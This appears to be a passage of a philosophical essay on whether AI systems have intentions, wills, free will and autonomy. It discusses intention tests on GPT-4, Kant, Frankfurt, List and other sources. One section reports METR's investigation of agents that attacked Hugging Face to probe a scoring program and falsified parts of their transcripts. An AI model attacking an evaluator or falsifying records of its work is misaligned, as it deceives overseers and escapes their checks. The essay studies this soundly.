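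In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep the central comparison but correct what they see as a mistake about luck. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent that intends to affect something intends the best result it thinks possible. Suppose the customer occasionally meets the vehicle at the depot and takes the parcel 20 minutes early. The vehicle would then intend to save those 20 minutes, not the 5 it actually saves by crossing the bed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed something similar about lottery tickets, where they thought "hopes" was a better word than "intends".

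Ward and colleagues therefore tie intention to *settings*, the different ways in which chance factors can turn out. Their definition, slightly condensed, has an agent intentionally cause outcomes O in setting e by following policy π when:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y, each paired with a set of settings, and e is among the settings for O.
2. Some alternative policy would have at least as high an expected utility as π does, if the outcomes in Y took, in those settings, the values that π gives them.
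3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

On the lucky mornings, the parcel arrives early whatever route the vehicle planned, so condition 3 excludes those settings. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world. A vehicle whose camera doesn't distinguish flowers from grass therefore cannot intend to crush the flowers, even when they block the gate's sensor.

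These definitions capture aiming at an outcome, which is narrower than doing something intentionally. Anscombe's man at the pump may learn that the water is poisoned and keep pumping for his wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. A vehicle that registers the flowers and crosses anyway would be in a similar position, if it can act intentionally at all. Some legal notions of intent also include side effects that are almost certain.

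### The intention quotient

Calculating what a system intends requires its utilities and its model of the world, and an investigator after an accident may have neither. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, work from the policy alone. They ask how close it comes to making an event as likely as possible:

> intention quotient = (P_actual − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

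P_actual is the probability of the event under the system's policy, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve. Suppose the vehicle could make the chance of crushing flowers as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and its actual policy makes it 0.7. The lowest chance is not zero because the vehicle may still skid off the road. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The difference between the highest and lowest probabilities is the *scope of agency*. When it is small, the system could hardly have changed the result, so the quotient is weak evidence.

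Cano Córdoba and colleagues assess a sequence of events by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to moments with a larger scope of agency. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) applies this method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. He had programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose. Along the recorded path, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its average scope of agency was only 0.18, below the 0.5 he required. He then varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the event, both figures passed their thresholds, and the method correctly found evidence of intention.

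His threshold for the quotient was 0.75, so the delivery vehicle would just meet it, and its scope of agency would be more than sufficient. It would therefore show evidence of intending to crush flowers, even if it crossed the bed only to save time. The quotient measures how likely a policy makes an event, and a reliable side effect can be as likely as a goal. Varying the weather wouldn't help tell the two apart. The investigator would have to change what the vehicle gains by crossing, for example by making the road as fast as the short cut, and see whether it still crosses.

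A low quotient can also mislead. Cano Córdoba notes that a system may aim at something yet fall short of the best policy for it because its training stopped early, it is balancing several goals, or it trained in a slightly different environment. He also defines a system as committed to a goal if, from some moment onwards, its quotient stays high at every step except where the goal has become nearly impossible or nearly certain. This captures the persistence in Bratman's account, but a system would also meet this definition if it reconsidered everything at each step and always reached the same answer, whereas Bratman's traveller is committed because she has stopped reconsidering.

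### Securing the outcome and watching what changes

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test in which the investigator changes what an outcome depends on so that it is guaranteed. If the system then adopts a different policy, it had intended that outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the system always does what is best for it, whatever the investigator changes, and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original scores strictly higher. The flower bed example shows why the second condition is needed. Once early arrival is guaranteed, crossing the bed and keeping off it both score 5, so a vehicle that broke the tie by crossing again would seem not to have intended to arrive early.

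The route planner passes if it breaks ties suitably, and the trained game player fails because its policy is fixed, much as on Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The thermostat's result depends on what counts as a different policy. If the room is sure to be warm, the thermostat switches the heating off, but this changes only its output, not its policy, because it follows the same rule as before.

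That distinction is hard to maintain with language models. Ward and colleagues treat a model as having changed its policy whenever the meaning of its answer changes. By that standard, the thermostat would intend to warm the room. They accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, for intention in a handful of conversations. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

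In a game, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, steered towards that word, and moved on to "banana" once the user said it. "Monkey" had become a means of getting the user to say "banana", like the flattened flowers in front of the gate.

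Another result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added the explosive's name and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach this. Or it may have recognised the subject all along, and the extra words led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. A control could name the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's claim to know would not be the reason.

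### Inferring a motive from records

Investigators of real incidents usually have to start from what a system did. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers study its agents' records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the program that scored their test worked, not to steal the answers.

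The strongest support for this may be that, by METR's account, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers when they attacked. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. For the agents that knew they already had the answers, getting them can't have been the whole reason for the attack, by the same reasoning that made the crushed flowers a side effect. The belief about the check was apparently false, but that doesn't matter here because intention depends on what an agent believes.

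METR also reports limits that affect the inference. A small part of the activity is missing from the records. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was so much material that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Finally, hundreds of agents joined the attack, so a motive that fits the whole project may not fit every agent.

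One could test the inference by running the agents again with a full description of the scoring program. If they then left Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's reading. If they attacked it anyway, they may have had another aim, or training may have given them a habit of breaking into things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations to establish whether an agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The first question bears more directly on intention, because reinforcement in training can produce either an aim or a habit.

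### From what the objective favours to what the machine intends

A machine that maximises an objective does not necessarily intend every outcome the objective favours. Inferring intention this way is nearly right for the route planner, because it picks a route for its score, but "favours" has to mean that the outcome itself raises the score. Every high-scoring route might cross a flower bed even though crossing it adds nothing to the score.

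The argument fails for systems that were only trained on an objective. Ward and colleagues conclude that the CoinRun player, which ran past the coin, did not intend to get it. A player trained on levels with coins in many places changed course, so by their test it did intend to get the coin. Both players had the same objective, so we can't tell what a machine intends from its objective alone.

Some philosophers would object to this approach because a machine is not aware of its reasons. Anscombe's question doesn't apply to someone unaware of what he is doing. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes human agents as immediately aware of what they are doing and of their purpose in doing it. The vehicle's score causes it to cross the bed, but nothing in the vehicle registers that it is crossing *in order to* arrive early.

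The usual reply comes from *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among a system's inputs, outputs and other states. For a functionalist, being aware of one's reason means that information about one's aim is available for planning, correcting mistakes and answering questions. GPT-4 had something like this in the banana game, since it stated its intermediate aim and acted on it. Someone who thinks awareness requires conscious experience will reject this account. But Davidson's teacher shows that a person can make ten copies intentionally without knowing it, and it would take a further argument to show that experience is what the vehicle lacks. The functionalist reply gives less support to the claim that the vehicle has intentions, because the vehicle has no information about its own aim. A functionalist could say that the vehicle intends, in a thin sense,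 to arrive early, though it can't answer "Why?", or that it doesn't intend anything.

Another worry is that a machine's stated reasons may have little to do with what causes its actions. A language model learned from texts in which people explain themselves, so it could write a plausible explanation for almost any action. Functionalists can agree that the explanation proves little, because they take the intention to be whichever state controls the behaviour. To find that state, researchers can alter the written reasoning and see whether the action changes with it, or achieve the stated aim themselves and see whether the machine stops acting. People also sometimes give sincere but wrong explanations of their behaviour, and nobody concludes that they have no intentions.

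There is some reason to expect language models to have states that work like intentions. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues from earlier experiments that a model can infer what the writer of a text was probably trying to communicate, and that this representation then shapes what the model writes, much as a person's intention shapes her words. A sceptic can reply that a novelist also represents a murderer's intentions, but they lead her to write a scene, not to kill anyone. That comparison seems fair for a chatbot but less convincing for an agent connected to a payment service, because when the agent writes that a traveller intends to buy a ticket, the ticket gets bought.

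## What a will is, and what agency remains without one

Someone may grant that the language-model agent intends to buy the ticket and still object that it has no will. This objection can mean different things because philosophers have used "will" in very different senses. Thomas Hobbes thought that a dog has a will, while Immanuel Kant thought that only a rational being does.

### The last appetite

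For Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, the will is an event and not a faculty. In *Leviathan* (1651) he describes appetites and aversions as small motions inside the body towards or away from something. When a person considers doing something, appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about it alternate until she does it or gives it up as impossible. Hobbes called this series deliberation. The will is the last appetite or aversion in the series, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting. He concluded that animals that deliberate must also have a will. Elsewhere he gave the example of a horse that shies from a strange shape and then comes on again to avoid the spur.

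The route planner comes close to this. With a penalty of 2 for every minute near the school, route C scores 3, B scores 5 and A scores 2. If the planner examines them in that order, C leads until B overtakes it, and A fails to overtake B. The van takes whichever route is leading when the search stops. The thermostat has nothing to alternate between. The game player plays the move its policy selects, so it has at most an appetite without deliberation.

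Hobbes wouldn't deny the planner a will just for being mechanical, since he opens *Leviathan* by asking why we shouldn't say that a watch has an artificial life. It's more doubtful that the planner has an appetite. Hobbes linked appetite to pleasure and to whatever helps the motions that keep a body alive, and a score of 5 neither pleases the planner nor helps keep it alive. A Hobbesian who keeps that link can deny the planner a will, but on the grounds that it isn't alive, which has little to do with how it chooses. Without the link, a Hobbesian has to grant that the planner has a will.

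### Acting on the idea of a law

Kant's account, unlike Hobbes's, separates a person who keeps a promise because she thinks she ought to from one whose strongest urge happens to be to keep it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. He called that capacity the will. A stone falls as the law of gravity describes without having any idea of the law.

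Principles take the form of imperatives for people. A *hypothetical imperative* directs an action as the means to an end ("if you want this, do that"), whereas a categorical imperative applies whatever one wants. Kant remarked that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as hypothetical imperatives, if each works. All hypothetical imperatives rest on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within her power, so far as reason governs her.

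A machine can behave as an imperative directs without following it, so a maximiser can look like the ideal follower of such imperatives without being one. The route planner takes B, as directed by "If you want to cross town as fast as the limit allows on every trip, take B", but that alone doesn't show that it follows the imperative. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine programmed to fire at anything blue. An onlooker might think its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world, yet a hologram would defeat it, because its builders had that goal but coded only the firing rule. Unlike the robot, the route planner contains a score and a limit and derives the route from them, so in a thin sense it does represent the principle on which it acts.

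The planner still lacks an end in Kant's sense. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he held that other people can force me to act as a means to their ends, but they can't force me to *have* an end, because only I can make something my end. When the owner sets speed as the planner's objective, the planner doesn't have to adopt it. The courier does have to adopt her employer's aims, and she might only pretend to.

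An imperative also expresses what someone *ought* to do, and Kant thought this makes sense only for a will that might do otherwise. No imperative would apply to a perfectly good will, because it would do the right thing anyway. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has similarly argued that the means-end principle can guide a person only if she can violate it. The planner can have a wrong map or a faulty chip, but it can't work out that B is best and then take A out of laziness. Its reliability is therefore no evidence that it follows an imperative. But the absence of such lapses doesn't prove that the planner has no will, since a perfectly good will wouldn't have them either.

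The language-model agent is harder to dismiss. It can write that 400 euros is the most it may spend, work out that a 380-euro flight with a 45-euro bag breaks the limit, and then either drop the flight or book it anyway. If the written principle controls the booking, the agent meets a good part of Kant's description. It is unclear, though, whether the agent has adopted the traveller's end or training has disposed it to serve whatever end a request contains. Most present systems seem closer to the second case, since they will help the next user with the opposite aim just as readily. A taxi driver also takes passengers wherever they ask, but she has an end of her own in driving.

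### Wanting one desire to win

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built on a view of the will similar to Hobbes's, in which a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act. People also have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. An addict who hates his addiction, by contrast, wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called the addict's kind of desire a *second-order volition*.

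A being with no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons, along with a second addict who has the same cravings as the first but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A wanton still has a will, and may be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

So a system that scores its own plans and rejects the bad ones can still be a wanton. When the route planner discards A, it evaluates a route, not a motive for choosing routes. Suppose we try to let it rank motives by giving it one scoring rule for speed, another for quiet, and a third that lets quiet govern in term time and speed in the holidays. It would then take C in term time and, with no other limit, A in the holidays. But a programmer could merge all three into a single rule that uses the date as an input, and the van would take the same route every day as before. It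 is hard to believe that merging the rules would remove a second-order volition, so the third rule probably was not one.

The planner always follows its top rule, whereas the unwilling addict can act against his preference about his desires. Language models sometimes seem to do the same. In Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure again but didn't. Perhaps it preferred that care guide its actions, but a tendency to finish early was stronger. Or it may have written what a careful person would write without having any such preference.

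One test would be whether a model does anything to help the losing side of an inner conflict. A smoker who wants to quit may give her cigarettes to a friend. Similarly, a model could write a check that stops it from building until it has measured each block three times. If a system did this reliably, in many kinds of task and without being asked, there would be a fair case that it is more than a wanton.

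Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than the craving does. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires as well. Frankfurt's answer was that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series, which Watson found arbitrary. The example of machines seems to support Watson, since adding a fourth scoring rule above the third would be easy and would bring the planner no closer to being a person. Watson proposed to distinguish wanting something from *valuing* it, which means judging it worth having. The planner makes no such judgement at any level. Whether the language-model agent makes one depends on the dispute about acting for reasons.

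### Free will as a checklist

Whether a will is *free* is a separate question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) argues that free will in AI is much less far-fetched than it sounds. List bases his definition on what courts look for when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. To have free will, a system must be an intentional agent, sometimes have alternative possibilities, and have causal control over its actions. List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think of it as meeting them.

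*Intentional agency* requires acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of states. Critics reply that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts and may only be producing statistically likely text. In response, List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that accurate internal beliefs could help a system predict text, even though nobody trained it to have any. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that track places and dates. These points support only the claim that language models have beliefs. List offers no comparable evidence that they have stable desires, which is the more doubtful claim for a trained network.

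For *alternative possibilities*, List argues that any explanation of behaviour by goals already assumes options. Economists who explain a purchase assume that the shopper could have bought something else. List argues that a computer can have options too, even if it is deterministic and its state at any moment fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A language-model agent typically picks its words using a random-number generator, which may itself be a deterministic program. If it is, the exact state of the machine allows only the Thursday flight. A description of what the agent believes and wants leaves out the generator's state, so both the Thursday and Friday flights remain possible at that level.

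A roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes at the level gamblers use to describe it, but it doesn't choose among them. List can say that the wheel isn't an agent, but then the second condition adds little to the first. Maximisers raise a further difficulty, because if we describe the route planner by its map, its scoring rule and its per-trip limit, only B is possible even at that level. List's treatment of people suggests an answer. He never orders alcohol in restaurants and his friends can predict this, yet he says the choice is still his. An alternative in this sense seems to be an option that the agent could compare with others, whichever one it prefers. The planner has such alternatives as long as its filter leaves more than one route.

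*Causal control* means that the system's goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. In List's example, his intention to vote yes makes the difference because he would not raise his arm without it, and with it he would also raise his arm in other similar circumstances. The exact pattern of firing in his brain is too specific to make the difference, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm. A machine has causal control if its goals and representations explain its actions better than its low-level states do.

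The planner does well here, although only its owner can change its objective. List points out that nobody controls everything that shaped their preferences, and that judges don't require it. This addresses how preferences were formed better than it addresses someone else's power to change them now. If an employer could reset a courier's desires every morning, we would doubt that she was free, however well those desires explained her deliveries.

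List does not want to attribute free will to every optimiser. He excludes the thermostat and a chess computer because we can explain both equally well without mentioning choice. For the chess computer, a fixed rule determines each position from the one before. But the short way to state that rule is "make the move that scores highest", which refers to the objective, as he concedes in a footnote. Orseau and colleagues counted AlphaGo's policy network as an agent for much the same reason, so excluding the chess computer looks hard to justify. In an earlier draft, List set a stricter condition, that the agential description be *indispensable*.

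The test also seems to make free will depend on how good our other explanations are. A language model would then lose its free will if engineers learned to explain it from its circuits. List can avoid this by treating a good explanation as an indicator of a real capacity, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive. Losing the licence doesn't remove the skill.

The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied a similar three-part test in "Artificial intelligence and free will" (2025). One of his cases is Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play the videogame Minecraft. It proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, corrects the code when it fails, and saves working code for reuse. Martela concludes that Voyager has *functional* free will, because we can't make sense of its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, options and control. Since Voyager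 moves from one task to the next without a person in between, it is a better reply than List's comparison with a hibernating animal to the complaint that AI systems only react to prompts.

The strongest objection is that Voyager's designers wrote the loop that requests each new task and told Voyager to discover as many different things as possible. This explains why Voyager proposes *some* task without mentioning a choice. But it doesn't explain why Voyager pursues iron rather than fish, and Martela's explanation is the only practical one for that.

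### Dogs, companies and dishwashers

Kant allowed that animals choose, but he thought that impulse determines their choices. Almost everyone would still call a dog that fetches a ball an agent. So agency without a will in Kant's sense is familiar. Such an agent pursues goals, adjusts to obstacles and prefers one course to another, but it does not adopt principles or ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. The route planner has even less than this, because its goals do not come from hunger or attachment, as the dog's do.

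Companies, unlike dogs, have no appetites but do have principles, which they write down, apply and sometimes revise. Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of offices and rules for reaching decisions. In his example, directors of the oil company Gulf vote to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons, but because they voted under the company's rules, the act is also the company's, done for the company's reasons.

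In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact argument that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. Suppose three directors agree to buy a driverless van only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

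If the directors vote on every question, the company holds that the van is safe and affordable but that it shouldn't buy the van, which contradicts its own rule. To be consistent, the company can vote on only the two premises and let the conclusion follow. It then buys the van even though two of its three directors are against buying it. So we can't work out the company's judgement on whether to buy the van by counting its directors' opinions on that question.

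The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate intentions. He argued that only a company's members have real intentions, and that saying the company intends something is either a figure of speech or a way of describing it *as if* it had a mind. He would presumably say that each director intended to follow the voting procedure, and that these intentions fully explain the purchase of the van. The table shows that the company's decision depends on the procedure as well as on opinions about buying, but Velasquez could accept this, so it doesn't refute him.

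His objection has less force against machines, because a machine has no members. The nearest equivalent is the view, which *Machine Intentions* examines, that any agency a machine has derives from its designers. But people carry out every step of the company's purchase and intend something by it, whereas no person intends the particular booking when the language-model agent books a flight at three in the morning. One can hold that the agent doesn't intend it either, but then the only intention behind the choice of flight is the general one that the agent find something cheap.

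A company that exists to make money is also a maximiser under constraints, at least in economics textbooks. *Desire homuncularism* argues that such a goal is "thin", because many different states of the world would satisfy it and someone could fake success by altering the numbers in a spreadsheet. A volunteer club is harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive each member about the things that member cares about. The paper gives the thinness of such goals as a reason we hesitate to say that AlphaGo cares about winning, however rich its model of the game. The same applies to the route planner, which would score just as well on a false map.

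Luciano Floridi describes today's AI as "agency without intelligence". In a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, he argued that engineers have built systems that can act successfully without needing to be intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates very differently from a person at a sink, partly because its makers built a small box suited to what it can do. Floridi thinks that people increasingly adapt the wider world to AI in the same way. This describes the route planner very well, since it is given a ready-made map and list of costs. It fits the language-model agent less well, since the websites that agent uses were built for people.

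Others dispute the "without intelligence" part of Floridi's view. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, whom List cites as a contrast, argue that the leading language models are already early examples of general intelligence. But the part that matters for the will doesn't depend on who is right, because success at a task, intelligent or not, doesn't show whether the system has taken up the task as an end.

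### Whether a chess program wants to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody. They ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, wants to win, and answer that this is "between you and your dictionary". In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, they say that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it behaves as though it does. Such an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

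Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, on the same website, starts with a thermostat, which will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. A digger wasp is more flexible, though perhaps not by much. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's dead cricket a few inches while she was inspecting her burrow. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported repeating this forty times with the same result. In another colony, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

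By this standard Stockfish wants checkmate. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* points out that being able to win however the opponent moves is the same thing as reliably steering the board towards checkmate. The van's planner is a weaker case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mapping AI wants to reach its destination. Even on their own definition, the objection is right for a planner that sets the route in advance and never learns of a closed road.

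"Consciousness Still Matters", an essay in the online magazine The Hinternet, rejects the remark about dictionaries and argues that whether an AI wants anything, and whether it is conscious, matters for predicting what it will do. It also says the two authors first predict that AI will develop hostile intentions, then retreat to insisting that it makes no difference whether AI has intentions at all.

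The dictionary remark is correct once everybody agrees on how a system behaves. But most predictions are about behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and the choice of word can affect those predictions. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* argues that a useful category has to reflect which features occur together in the world. A person who wants to win at chess may also practise the night before, try to unsettle her opponent, and protest if someone takes the board away. Stockfish only picks moves, so anyone who expected the rest because they had heard that it "wants to win" would be wrong about how it behaves.

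*Taboo Your Words* recommends dropping a disputed word and saying what one means without it. People who disagree about whether Stockfish wants to win can still agree that it will find a strong reply to almost any legal move, and that it won't try to stop a technician from unplugging it in the middle of a game. After a few more questions like these, no prediction about Stockfish is left that depends on whether it wants to win. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a much more general system would try to stop the technician, and deciding whether the word "want" applies to it can't settle whether it would.

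It also doesn't help to say that the machine is only following instructions. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, argues that goal-directed behaviour is a property of an AI's training and not evidence of independent agency. It mentions Rice's theorem, by which no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like, and warns against mistaking our failure to understand a program for a sign that it has desires. The warning is fair, but a tendency that came from training can steer behaviour as reliably as one from any other source. As one of the blog's readers replied, our inability to predict a program from its code is also a reason to try Dennett's intentional stance.

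That leaves consciousness, and Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) describes one way it could affect what we predict about a machine. It holds that people form new motives by imagining possible futures and finding that they like or detest them, and that this ability depends on consciousness, which computers lack. If so, we can predict that an unconscious machine will never acquire an aim that didn't grow out of its present circumstances.

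Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* that planning doesn't seem to require experience. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, presumably felt nothing. They also appeal to AIXI, an equation for an ideal planner in which no step involves anything like awareness. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it can't show that a machine we could build would be able to plan without consciousness, and they acknowledge that some subtler feature of real thinking might require it. Their better argument is that different mechanisms can do the same job, as when fireflies and anglerfish produce light by different means. Even if people use conscious feeling to weigh up imagined futures, a machine might weigh them up in another way.

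The charge of a retreat also fails as it stands. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superhuman AI would not be conscious, and they expect the same catastrophe either way. Their forecast may well be wrong, but it would depend on a machine becoming conscious only if pursuing long-term goals in the real world required consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

The essay is right on a narrower point, that if consciousness plays some part in planning, learning that a system was conscious would tell us something about what it might do, much as learning that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal tells us how it feeds its young. Researchers can put a program in a sealed test to see whether it interferes with being switched off, but they currently have no agreed way to find out whether it feels anything.

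## What "autonomous" means, and whether a maximiser qualifies

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without anyone guiding it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds this use "oddly weak", because the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and philosophers reserve it for the ability to choose one's own goal or principle. A self-driving car chooses when to brake and turn, but somebody else decided that it should drive safely and efficiently to a given address. Other writers tie autonomy to learning or to authority, and a machine can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the others.

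### Working without intervention

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems partly as systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its preamble explains this as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. This is *operational autonomy*, and the Act requires only a little of it. A thermostat that runs all winter untouched has that much autonomy, but it falls outside the Act because an AI system must also infer from its input how to produce its output.

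Developers can decide how much of this independence a machine has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the level doesn't depend on ability, they keep the model, tools and request the same across levels. In their example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level, she plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms while she browses. At the second, the agent drafts a plan that she can edit, they divide the tasks, and she can take over at any time. At the third, the agent plans and does the work, and she can comment or pause it but may be unable to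 take over.

They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. If the language-model agent that books flights must ask a second program to approve each step, it has little autonomy by their definition, even if no human is ever involved. By the Act's wording, the pair has a great deal. Whether "low autonomy" means that a person is keeping watch therefore depends on the definition in use.

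### Learning and authority

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a different standard, by which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. They illustrate the danger of built-in knowledge with the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging movements without it.

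By this standard the thermostat and the route planner have no autonomy. The game player has a good deal, since it learned its moves. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) similarly call agents autonomous if they are programmed to learn for themselves how to act across many situations. So nobody can completely foresee what such an agent will do, but people still set the objectives, rewards and constraints it learns to satisfy. Wright and Sparks doubt that machines will ever have the freedom that Kant's kind of autonomy requires.

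Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a *mandate* over it, meaning a record, which they can revoke, of what they have authorised it to do on their behalf. On this definition, an agent could have received every goal from someone else and still be autonomous, provided that nobody kept the authority to override or withdraw those goals. A machine with an owner can also be autonomous, since an owner who can only switch it off has power over it but no mandate.

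Most machines that people call autonomous fail this test. Ferreira counts a driverless car as *delegated* if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A thermostat's set point is also a minimal mandate. But he doesn't count the thermostat as an agent, because it reacts to a fixed threshold and appraises nothing. His example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. This is surprising, because if the programmers can still replace the reward and retrain the program, they seem to keep the kind of authority that makes an agent delegated on his account.

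Under this definition, an agent can also become autonomous without changing. If the only person with authority over a booking agent dies and nobody inherits that authority, the agent becomes autonomous, though it keeps watching fares as before. A human courier works under a mandate all day, but nobody would conclude that she can't run her own life. Ferreira's definition is useful for working out who must answer for a machine, but it reveals little about how the machine relates to its own goals.

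### Self-government

*Self-government* means acting on ends and principles that are one's own and that one can examine and revise. Kant's version is the most demanding. In the *Groundwork* he called a will autonomous if it is a law to itself, and *heteronomous* if it takes its law from something outside it. In one of his examples, a person who tells the truth only to keep her good name takes her rule from something she wants, and if she stopped wanting it she would have no reason to be truthful. An autonomous will rejects lying even where it would bring no disgrace, because nobody could rationally will that everyone act on the same principle.

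For Kant, a rule comes from "outside" if it doesn't come from the person's reason, so acting on her own wish for a good name is heteronomy. By this standard, writing its own scoring rule wouldn't make the route planner autonomous, because it would still act on a rule of the form "take B, because B scores highest". A person who buys lunch because she is hungry also acts on a rule of this form, but Kant thought she was autonomous because she could also act on a principle that didn't depend on her hunger.

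Most recent theories require less. Formosa and colleagues describe two kinds of condition in them. *Authenticity* requires that the values and desires a person acts on be her own rather than the result of manipulation or oppression. *Competency* requires skills, such as reflecting critically on one's values, and attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect and self-trust. An autonomous person also needs worthwhile options. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit makes a choice but isn't directing his life, because he can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

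They place current AI systems near the bottom of the scale. A driverless car has a basic *machine autonomy* that a remote-controlled car lacks. They argue that no current system can critically revise the values it acquired in training. A language model can't develop self-respect, even though it can write "I respect myself".

The reason for requiring self-respect may apply to machines as well as humans. A woman raised to believe that her judgement is worthless may defer to others even when she can see that they are wrong, so her skill at reflection does her little good. Something similar could happen to a language model if its training rewarded agreement with the user. It might produce a sound criticism of a plan, then drop the criticism as soon as the user objected.

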